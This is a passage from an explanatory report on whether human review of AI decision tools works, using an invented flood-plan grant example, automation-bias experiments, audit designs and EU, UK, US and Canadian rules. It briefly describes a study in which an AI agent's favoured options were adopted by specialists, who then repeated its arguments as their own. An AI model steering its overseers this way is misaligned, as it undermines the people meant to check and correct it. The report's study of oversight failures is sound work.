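Like the Greek experiment, this one suggests that people accept an AI's negative results too easily. But *Warning people about the risk of AI error* (Vicente and Matute, 2026) found no clear difference in how readily people followed a biased AI's false positives and false negatives. Its participants were classifying images of invented tissue samples, though, so no applicant stood to lose anything from either answer.

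Other research on explanations is also mixed. SmarterArticles' *When AI Should Not Explain Itself* (2026) describes experiments by Cohen, Kraus and colleagues in which people caught 16.2% of an AI's errors when it explained its answer and 37.5% when it showed only its confidence. However, the differences between the four kinds of support they tested narrowly missed statistical significance. The researchers first published the work under a title about a "persuasion paradox", but after revising it in August 2026 they conclude that no single kind of support works best everywhere.

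Whether the reviewer can check the model's reasons quickly may matter most. *Trusting the Tool* cites research finding that explanations reduce over-reliance when verifying the AI's answer is much easier than doing the task alone. If the model writes that the evacuation route on page 14 crosses the flood zone on page 9, a reviewer can check this in a minute. But if it writes that the plan lacks a coherent strategy, the reviewer has to read the whole plan or take the model's word for it.

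The ministry could therefore show the reviewer page references and short quotations, but withhold the model's general judgements until the reviewer has reached a result. Even accurate references direct the reviewer only to the passages the model found. A reviewer who reads only those will miss the sentence that refers to the regional evacuation plan, which the model also missed.

Reviewers also need to check the model's reasons when its result is right. In MIT Solve's audit, people thought at least one of the AI tool's listed reasons was wrong in 53% of the cases where they agreed with the tool that an application should fail. They considered 63% of its longer written explanations good enough to send to applicants. If a reviewer confirms a correct failure but passes on the wrong reason, the municipality may spend a year improving the wrong chapter.

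A ministry might try to prevent careless agreement by requiring reviewers to write their own reasons. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* recommends this whether reviewers agree or disagree with the model. The rule is sensible because confirming the model is always less work if only overrides need a justification. But written reasons do not prove that the reviewer thought independently.

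In *Who's Aligned to Whom?*, Herdagdelen, Joren and Tamkin had 50 specialists in causal inference analyse data with an AI agent and recommend a policy. For each of several decisions, the researchers randomly chose which of two defensible options the agent would favour. On the analytical decisions, the specialists chose the option the agent favoured 86% of the time, compared with the 50% expected by chance. When they later justified their choices, 77% of them repeated the agent's arguments, sometimes almost word for word, and only 15% mentioned the agent. More than half considered the final recommendation more their own than the agent's.

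Both options were defensible, so these specialists were not making errors. Flood-plan reviewers face the same kind of choice when they decide whether a town weighed costs and benefits well enough. The model may decide many such questions even though the files contain an official's name and well-written reasons.

### Warnings

The ministry could tell reviewers that the model makes mistakes. Vicente and Matute tested warnings in three experiments. Participants diagnosed a fictitious disease from the proportion of dark and light cells in a tissue sample, which they could do well without help. An AI gave them recommendations that were systematically wrong for some samples.

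In the first experiment, some of the 175 students read that the AI was wrong 20% of the time and others that it was right 80% of the time. The statements are equivalent, but those who read about the errors followed fewer of the wrong recommendations. In the second experiment, a general warning about AI errors and bias also helped. A ministry should therefore tell its reviewers that 19% of the failed plans deserve to pass, rather than that 81% of the failures are right.

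In the third experiment, participants who received both the warning and the AI's help still made more errors than a group that classified the samples without AI recommendations. The EU's AI Act relies partly on users' awareness of such risks, but awareness alone did not eliminate the additional errors in this experiment.

Vicente and Matute also found that participants who had worked with the biased AI tended to repeat its errors when they later classified samples on their own, though the warnings reduced this effect. If the same thing happens with flood plans, a reviewer who has spent months with a model that scores volunteer-run plans too low may mark them down even without seeing the model's score. The ministry should therefore draw some of the experts for its blind audits from people who do not work with the model every day, because those who do may have learned its errors and so fail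 to notice them.

### Workload

Reviewers with too little time can't check much, whatever they know about the model. *When Helpfulness Overrides Causal Caution* (2026) summarises work by Parasuraman and Manzey (2010), who attribute over-reliance on automation to how people divide their attention. People with several tasks give less attention to a system that usually works. *Man and machine* also cites evidence that workload affects how people respond to decision aids. Neither source gives a caseload above which review stops working, so a ministry has to find its own limit.

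If a proper review takes two hours, each expert's 33 or so failed plans will take about 66 hours, or more than eight full days. If an expert gets only three days, that leaves about 43 minutes per plan, and the ministry should expect late results or superficial reviews. It would do better to check fewer plans thoroughly and say openly that it has not checked the others.

The software can record how long each review takes. An expert who confirms a failure after four minutes can't have read a 60-page plan, though a missing annex might justify such a quick decision. A long review proves less, because the expert may have been doing something else for part of that time.

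Giving reviewers fewer cases does not guarantee their attention either if those cases rarely contain errors. Harvard's D^3 Institute cites a 2022 field experiment by Fabrizio Dell'Acqua as an example of recruiters relying too much on an AI that performed impressively. Wharton's *When Better AI Makes Oversight Harder* describes research by Hamsa Bastani and Gérard Cachon, who argue that as AI becomes more reliable, motivating people to oversee it will become harder and more expensive for organisations. In the invented example, about one in five of the failed plans a reviewer sees contains an error. If a better model reduced this to one in 200, most of the 20 experts would each review 33 plans that contained no errors, so a careful expert and a careless one would usually produce the same results.

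### Known-answer cases

The ministry can tell careful reviewers from careless ones by including some plans for which it already knows the right result. Reviewers should know that such plans exist but not which ones they are. Exam boards in England monitor markers in a similar way, by giving them some scripts that senior examiners have already marked.

The blind audit is the best source of known-answer cases because it finds errors that the model really made. The ministry can remove the municipality's name, keep the model's wrong score and reasons, and put the plan back among the others. Made-up errors tend to be easier to find. If the ministry deletes a whole chapter from a good plan, almost every reviewer will notice, but that is weak evidence that they would spot a reference to a regional plan.

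Some of the known-answer cases must be plans that the model was right to fail. Otherwise, a reviewer who overrides every result would get a perfect score. The mix should also resemble the real cases. If the ministry adds dozens of errors in one week, reviewers will become suspicious and check more carefully than usual.

Suppose each of the 20 experts receives five wrongly failed plans, and together they catch 60 of the 100. The ministry can then estimate their overall catch rate at 60%, give or take about 10 percentage points. Five plans are too few to judge any single expert, since one who catches three of them could have a true rate anywhere from about 15% to 95%. The ministry should combine results over several rounds before it judges individuals, and use the early results for training.

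The 100 extra plans, and the correctly failed plans that must accompany them, increase the workload by at least 15%. But they ensure that reviewers regularly see errors even when the model rarely makes any, which gives reviewers a reason to stay alert and keeps them in practice. This argument seems sound, but it is based more on reasoning than on trials with public officials.

### What a low override rate can hide

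The override rate is the share of checked results that reviewers change. It is easy to count, and a ministry might take a low rate as proof that its model is good. But the rate depends on the reviewers as well as the model:

override rate = c × e + f × (1 − e)

Here e is the share of the model's results that are wrong, c is the share of wrong results reviewers change, and f is the share of correct results they change. If reviewers change 27 of the 666 failures, the override rate is 4%. At least three situations could produce this rate.

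| Invented example: 27 overrides among 666 failed plans | Wrongly failed by the model | Errors that reviewers correct | Correct failures that reviewers overturn | Wrongly failed after review |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Good model, attentive reviewers | 27 | 27 | 0 | 0 |
| Weaker model, inattentive reviewers | 126 | 27 | 0 | 99 |
| Perfect failures, mistaken reviewers | 0 | 0 | 27 | 0 |

The ministry's statistics would be the same in all three situations. In the second, 99 municipalities wrongly lose their eligibility. In the third, the review's only effect is that 27 inadequate plans pass.

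A falling override rate is just as hard to interpret. If it drops from 12% to 4% over a year, the supplier may have improved the model, or the reviewers may have stopped checking its assessments. A high rate can mean that the model is poor or that the reviewers distrust it for no good reason.

Known-answer cases supply the missing numbers. If they show that reviewers change 60% of wrong failures and 5% of correct ones, and the override rate is 15.4%, the ministry can solve the equation for the model's error rate:

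e = (override rate − f) / (c − f) = (15.4 − 5) / (60 − 5) = 19%

This is the Rogan–Gladen correction again, with the reviewers in place of the medical test. It gives the true share of wrong failures in the invented example, 126 out of 666, or about 19%. But the estimate depends on the quality of the known-answer cases. If they were too easy, and reviewers therefore appeared to catch 80% of errors, the same calculation would put the share at only about 14%.

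A more direct check is to have other experts judge a random sample of the results that reviewers confirmed, without seeing the model's score or the first reviewer's decision. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* also recommends auditing cases where the reviewer agreed with the model, to detect rubber-stamping. If reviewers catch 60% of the model's incorrect failures and overturn no correct ones, a sample of 100 confirmed failures should contain eight or nine that deserved to pass. If they catch only 21%, it should contain about 15.

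The ministry shouldn't try to solve the problem by setting a target for overrides. Reviewers who had to change 10% of the results could meet the target by picking plans at random, and most of their changes would be wrong.

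## What do laws and official rules require of human review?

The main European and North American rules on human review don't set a target for how often reviewers should override an assessment or a minimum time for reading a case. Most of them depend on whether a person really made the decision, which is harder to prove than whether a person signed it. Several give rights only to individuals, so a student or a benefit claimant may be able to demand a proper review when a municipality can't.

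### When a score is already the decision

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) protects people whose personal data an organisation uses. Article 22 protects them from decisions that software makes alone, if those decisions have legal effects for them or affect them about as seriously. The leading case is the EU Court of Justice's *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), usually called *SCHUFA* after the German credit agency.

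A lender refused a woman a loan after SCHUFA, a German credit agency, sent it negative information about her. SCHUFA told her the score and described its method in general terms, but it withheld the weights as a trade secret and argued that its customers made the actual decisions. According to the German court that referred the case, banks almost always refused a loan when the score was too low. The EU's Court of Justice held that calculating a score is itself an automated decision if the lender draws strongly on it. Otherwise, the Court of Justice reasoned, people like her could not get an explanation from anyone. The agency would owe them none because it had made no decision, and the lender generally would not know how the score was calculated.

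The Court treats Article 22 as a ban that applies even if nobody invokes it. The exceptions are decisions necessary for a contract, authorised by law, or made with the person's explicit consent. A public body that wants a model to decide alone will usually need a law that authorises this. That law must at least let people obtain human intervention, give their view and contest the decision, and it must require measures to minimise errors and prevent discrimination.

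It is less clear how far the judgment applies when a ministry runs the model itself. A court might treat the model's score as one step in the ministry's own decision, since the ministry can explain both. But if officials merely sign off the scores, the ministry's decision would still be solely automated. Under guidelines that the EU's data protection authorities endorsed in 2018, the review must be more than a token gesture, and the reviewer must have the authority and competence to change the decision.

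The Court did not say how often a decision-maker must follow a score to draw "strongly" on it. A benefits office that follows its model in 96% of cases may look much like the banks that followed SCHUFA, but reviewers can also override a model rarely because it is usually right. To tell the difference, a court would need evidence such as the reviewers' results on cases where the correct answer is already known.

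### The EU AI Act

The AI Act regulates the software as well as its use, but its human oversight duties apply only to "high-risk" systems. Annex III lists the purposes that make a system high-risk. In the copy at artificialintelligenceact.eu, these include deciding whether individuals are eligible for "essential public assistance benefits and services", assessing learning outcomes (and therefore marking exams), and screening job applicants.

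artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Recital 58* gives healthcare, social security and housing assistance as examples of essential benefits, and describes the people who receive them as typically dependent on them. A research fellowship does not fit this description well. A refund for solar panels probably doesn't either, although help with heating costs for poor households might. The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) aim to settle such questions. On its page about essential services, the European Commission excludes a tool that only determines which official will handle an application, because the tool does not evaluate the applicant. Article 6 of the Act also exempts some listed systems that do only narrow procedural or preparatory work, unless they profile people.

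A model that scores municipal flood plans is not on the list, because it assesses a municipality's document rather than a person's eligibility. The list does include software that ranks emergency calls and software that marks geography answers, so the Act regulates both more strictly than software that assesses a town's evacuation plan.

For systems on the list, the Act divides responsibility between the provider, who develops the system, and the deployer, who uses it. The European Commission's *Article 14* requires the provider to design the system so that the people overseeing it can understand its limits, notice malfunctions, interpret its output correctly and "remain aware" of automation bias. They must also be able to disregard or reverse any result and to stop the system. The Act requires a second human check only for remote biometric identification, where two qualified people must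 separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it.

The European Commission's *Article 26* sets out the deployer's duties. A public body must choose overseers with the necessary competence, training and authority, and give them the support they need. The article does not mention time, but a reviewer given 43 minutes for a two-hour task could reasonably argue that the support is inadequate. The body must also monitor the system, suspend it if it presents a risk, and tell individuals when the system helps to make decisions about them. Public authorities may not use a high-risk system that is not in the EU's register.

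Deployers must normally keep the system's automatic logs for at least six months. These logs could show whether a reviewer opened the document. But six months may be too short if an applicant appeals late or a court hears the case a year later, so a public body should keep the logs until the time for appeals has passed.

Laux and Ruschemeier (2025), in *Automation Bias in the AI Act*, identify a mismatch in this division of duties: the provider must make automation bias known, but the bias occurs in the deployer's offices, where workload and management also affect it. They also expect the duty to be hard to enforce, because proving that a reviewer was biased requires knowing what an unbiased reviewer would have decided, and many cases have no agreed right answer. This objection is strongest for criteria that call for judgement. When the model fails a plan because it never received an annex,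 a known-answer case can prove that the reviewer was biased.

Even full compliance with the awareness duty may achieve little, because in experiments warnings reduced people's errors without removing the harm from biased advice. Laux and Ruschemeier quote an opinion in which the European Parliament warned that putting a human in the loop is not always a feasible corrective, but the Act's final text contains no such warning.

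Most of these duties do not apply yet. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), in force since 27 July 2026, postponed the date for Annex III systems from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027. A system already in use by then comes under the rules only if its design changes significantly, but systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 in any case. An exam authority that introduces a marking model in early 2027 could therefore use it for more than three years before the oversight duties apply.

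It is unclear whether a new model version counts as a significant change in design. The supplier might describe it as routine maintenance. But a new version can move scores by more than 100 points on a scale of 1,000, which could change whether a student near the pass mark passes.

The same regulation now lets organisations that use AI process sensitive data, such as ethnic origin, to detect and correct bias, even if the system is not high-risk. They may do this only where strictly necessary and with safeguards. The European Union gives the example of tools that assess applications for public permits and licences. Without such data, a public body could compare error rates by region or language but not by ethnicity.

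### The UK's test of meaningful involvement

The UK kept the GDPR after leaving the EU, but the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 replaced Article 22 with Articles 22A to 22D. They apply only to decisions made on or after 5 February 2026. *Automated decision-making in a post-DUAA world*, by Erskine-Fox, describes this as a change from a general prohibition with narrow exceptions to a more permissive system based on safeguards. Organisations may now let software make most significant decisions about people if they inform those people, let them respond, and give them access to human intervention and a way to contest the result. Stricter limits remain for sensitive data, such as health records.

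These safeguards apply when a significant decision involves no "meaningful human involvement". ICO's *What is ADM?* (2026), draft guidance from the UK's data protection regulator, breaks the test into three questions: whether the system makes a decision about a person, whether that decision is significant, and whether it is solely automated. The ICO advises organisations to consider the questions together, because someone who misidentifies the decision will look for human involvement at the wrong point. In one example, a hospital's software sorts incoming patients by urgency. The sorting is an automated decision if no one is meaningfully involved in it, even though doctors will treat the patients later.

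The same reasoning suggests that screening grant applications can be a decision, even if a panel later chooses the winners. CRANE let AI reject half of the applications to its cybersecurity call with no person involved. It is less clear whether those rejections were decisions "about a person". An application contains a researcher's name and record, but the funder judges a project, and the university often receives the money. The rejections might count as decisions about a person if the software scored the researcher's record, but not if it scored only the proposed methods.

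The law firm Keystone Law explains that the reviewer must be able to influence the decision before it takes effect and have the authority to change it. A later appeal is therefore a safeguard for an automated decision and does not make it a human one. Meeting these conditions is not enough, since an official may have full authority and never use it. Kennedys' *The UK DUA Act’s Reform Pillars* notes that the government can define "meaningful" more precisely through secondary legislation. In the meantime, the ICO (2026) has found evidence that organisations implement the requirement inconsistently.

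Exams in England have a rule that doesn't depend on data protection law. Tes' *Exams* reports that the regulator Ofqual told exam boards in September 2023 that they may not use AI as the sole marker. This is because Ofqual's rules, quoted in Gateway Qualifications' *AI not permitted as the sole marker of learners’ work*, define an assessor as "a person" who uses a set of criteria to judge what the learner has achieved.

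The definition describes an activity as well as a job title. An examiner who accepts the model's mark without looking at the answer has not judged it against the criteria, so the model is arguably still the sole marker. *Using AI to assist marking and feedback*, guidance from NCFE, another awarding organisation, similarly requires assessors to review the AI's output critically and remain fully accountable for the mark. But Ofqual's position leaves room for many arrangements between sole marking by AI and full marking by people, and the definition alone does not determine how much of an answer the examiner has to read.

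### American and Canadian rules for government agencies

In the US, federal agencies follow *Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust* (Vought, 2025), a memorandum from the White House's Office of Management and Budget (OMB). It defines AI as "high-impact" if its output is "a principal basis" for a decision with a legal, material, binding or significant effect on certain interests. These include access to government programmes and critical public services.

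Agencies must test high-impact AI before using it, assess its likely effects, monitor it and train the staff who work with it. Someone in the agency who did not help develop the system must review the impact assessment. People affected by a decision must have access to timely human review and a chance to appeal, where appropriate. Agencies had until 3 April 2026 to document these practices, and must stop using any high-impact system that does not comply. An agency's chief AI officer can waive requirements, but the agency must publish a summary of each waiver and the reasons for it.

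Small pilots are exempt under certain conditions. HUD's ten-recipient test of its grant-monitoring tool might have qualified, but a tool that checks every payment would not. OMB presumes that AI is high-impact when it serves as a principal basis for detecting fraudulent use of government services. That presumption could cover the HUD tool, depending on what officials do after it flags a payment.

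The memorandum does not explain when a human review is good enough to stop the AI's output being a principal basis for a decision. The fullest official answer is in the government personnel office's guidance on hiring, *Use of Artificial Intelligence in the Federal Hiring Process* (Kupor, 2026). Under the guidance, the answer depends on whether the official's own judgement or the AI's output supplied the justification for the decision. The output remains a principal basis if officials approve it without independently reviewing the underlying documents, or if they reject a candidate for reasons that merely restate the AI's.

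This is the most practical of the official tests because it specifies what an agency should look for in its files, but it is easy to satisfy on paper. The official should be able to reach the same result from the source documents alone, yet someone who has already seen the score can't easily know whether they could. Specialists who worked with an AI agent repeated its arguments as their own, and their files would probably have passed this test.

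Human review can therefore remove an American system from the strict category, which also removes the duty to run tests that might show the review doesn't work. Kupor reduces this problem by expecting agencies to check accuracy through samples and suggesting that they reconsider a classification if audits show that reviews are failing. EU law addresses the problem more firmly. The law firm Addleshaw Goddard notes that human involvement has no effect on whether a system is high-risk under the Commission's draft guidelines, so the provider of a high-risk system can't avoid the oversight rules by adding human review.

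Under Canada's Directive on Automated Decision-Making, a federal department completes a questionnaire that places each system at one of four impact levels, depending on how serious, lasting and reversible its effects are likely to be. A person must make the final decision at the two higher levels, but the system may make decisions without direct human involvement at the two lower ones. At every level, the department must explain decisions and tell people how they can challenge them.

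This approach saves reviewers' time for decisions that are hard to undo, but the level depends on a forecast by the department that wants to use the system. The rule that a person must make the final decision also doesn't specify what that person must do, so, as with the other rules, a reviewer could comply by quickly signing off.

### A flood plan confirmed in 30 seconds

Suppose the model in the invented example fails a municipality's 60-page flood plan because the evacuation chapter is too weak. An official reads the model's summary without opening the plan and confirms the failure after 30 seconds. The municipality loses its eligibility for a grant. The table applies each set of rules to this case as if the ministry were subject to it.

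| Rules | Do they cover this decision? | Does the confirmation count as real human review? | What can the municipality claim under them? |
|---|---|---|---|
| GDPR, Article 22 | Probably not, because it concerns a municipality | Probably not | Nothing |
| EU AI Act, Articles 14 and 26 | No, because the purpose is not on the high-risk list | They set conditions for oversight, not a test for each decision | Nothing |
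| UK, Articles 22A to 22D | Probably not, for the same reason as the GDPR | Probably not | Nothing |
| US budget office memorandum | Probably, because it also covers "entities" | No, on the personnel office's reasoning | No enforceable right |
| Canada's directive | Possibly, if a municipality counts as a client | Doubtful, if the impact level requires a human decision | An explanation and information about appeals |
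| Ofqual's rules | No, they cover only qualifications | No, if an examiner did the same with an answer | Nothing |

The 30 seconds are strong but not conclusive evidence. If the plan had failed because it had no evacuation chapter, the official could have confirmed this in 30 seconds by checking the table of contents. But the official did not open the plan, and the criterion concerned quality. Under the American reasoning, spending ten minutes on the model's summary would be no better, because the official would still not have looked at the plan.

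In Canada, whether a person must decide the municipality's case depends on how the department describes the harm. If the department treats the harm as one missed grant round, it might choose a lower level, at which the model could decide alone and the 30-second confirmation would not be required. If it includes the flooding the town could suffer without a barrier, the effects may be irreversible, and a person would have to decide.

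The American memorandum's definition of high-impact AI includes effects on an "individual or entity", which seems to cover a municipality, but the required human review and appeal are for "individuals". An agency could reasonably read the memorandum as requiring review and appeal for municipalities or as not requiring them. A municipality could not enforce its preferred reading through the memorandum itself, because Vought states that the document creates no rights for the public.

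European data protection law is clearer about municipalities, which have no rights under it because those rights belong to natural persons. A harder case is a flood plan that names the volunteer who coordinates the evacuation. If the model marks the plan down because it rates her as unqualified, it has used her personal data to assess her, and she may have some data protection rights. But the legal effect falls on the municipality, so Article 22 probably does not give her a right to contest the decision. The residents may suffer most, but their claim under Article 22 is even weaker because the model has not processed any data about them.

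The result would be different for a household that applied for a refund, because the applicant is an individual and a refusal has legal effects if the scheme entitles people to the money. Article 22 sets no minimum amount for legal effects, so it might cover even a €69 deduction, for which a full expert review would not be worth the cost. In such cases, a law that authorises the automated decision and gives applicants an easy way to reach a person is better than a reviewer who approves thousands of deductions without reading them.

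A municipality that these rules do not protect still has whatever rights ordinary administrative law gives it, such as a right to reasons or to an appeal. It can argue that the official did not consider the plan, as it could if the official had copied a colleague's opinion. But the municipality may first have to find out that a model was involved. The ministry could avoid much of this uncertainty by giving municipalities the same notice, explanation and human review that individuals receive.

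### Can a duty of human review legitimise a flawed tool?

Ben Green, who researches algorithms in government, argues that rules of this kind can do harm even when public bodies obey them. In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), he examines 41 policies and concludes that people are mostly unable to perform the oversight the policies expect. He also argues that the policies make it easier to adopt faulty or controversial algorithms, because the promise of human review gives a false sense of security. When something goes wrong, the agency and the supplier can blame the official who approved the result.

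Green would require an agency, before adopting an algorithm, to justify using one for that decision at all and to show evidence that the planned form of human oversight works. The public could then review the justification, and the agency could go ahead only after democratic approval.

One reply is that Green's first claim is too general. Even reviewers who miss many of the model's errors would save some of the wrongly failed municipalities. Without a duty to review, the ministry might use the same model and save none. This holds only if the ministry would have adopted the model anyway. If officials or parliament accepted it because a person would check every failure, the reviewed model should be compared with the experts who assessed the plans before, and the 50 municipalities that still lose their eligibility count against the rule. Green's second claim therefore depends on how often the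 promise of review changes the decision to adopt a tool, which is hard to measure.

Laux and Ruschemeier would keep the human reviewer but change the rules. They want the technical standards for the AI Act to refer to current research on automation bias, and both providers and deployers to be accountable for that bias. This would answer part of the criticism, since a supplier could no longer blame the reviewer for a screen that shows a persuasive but wrong score before it shows the plan. Green's question would remain, which is whether the ministry should use a model for this decision at all.

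Another reply is that human review has purposes besides catching errors. An official can hear the municipality's objection, depart from a rubric that does not fit, and take responsibility for the choice. Low catch rates do not refute this argument, but it supports only reviews in which the official does these things. The 30-second confirmation does not give the municipality a better decision or a hearing.

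Green's demand for evidence is the easiest part of his proposal to adopt because it requires no new law. Before the model affects any grant, the ministry could test its reviewers on cases with known answers, under their expected workload, and publish the share of errors they catch. If they caught only one error in five, the ministry could hardly tell parliament that their review makes the model safe to use.
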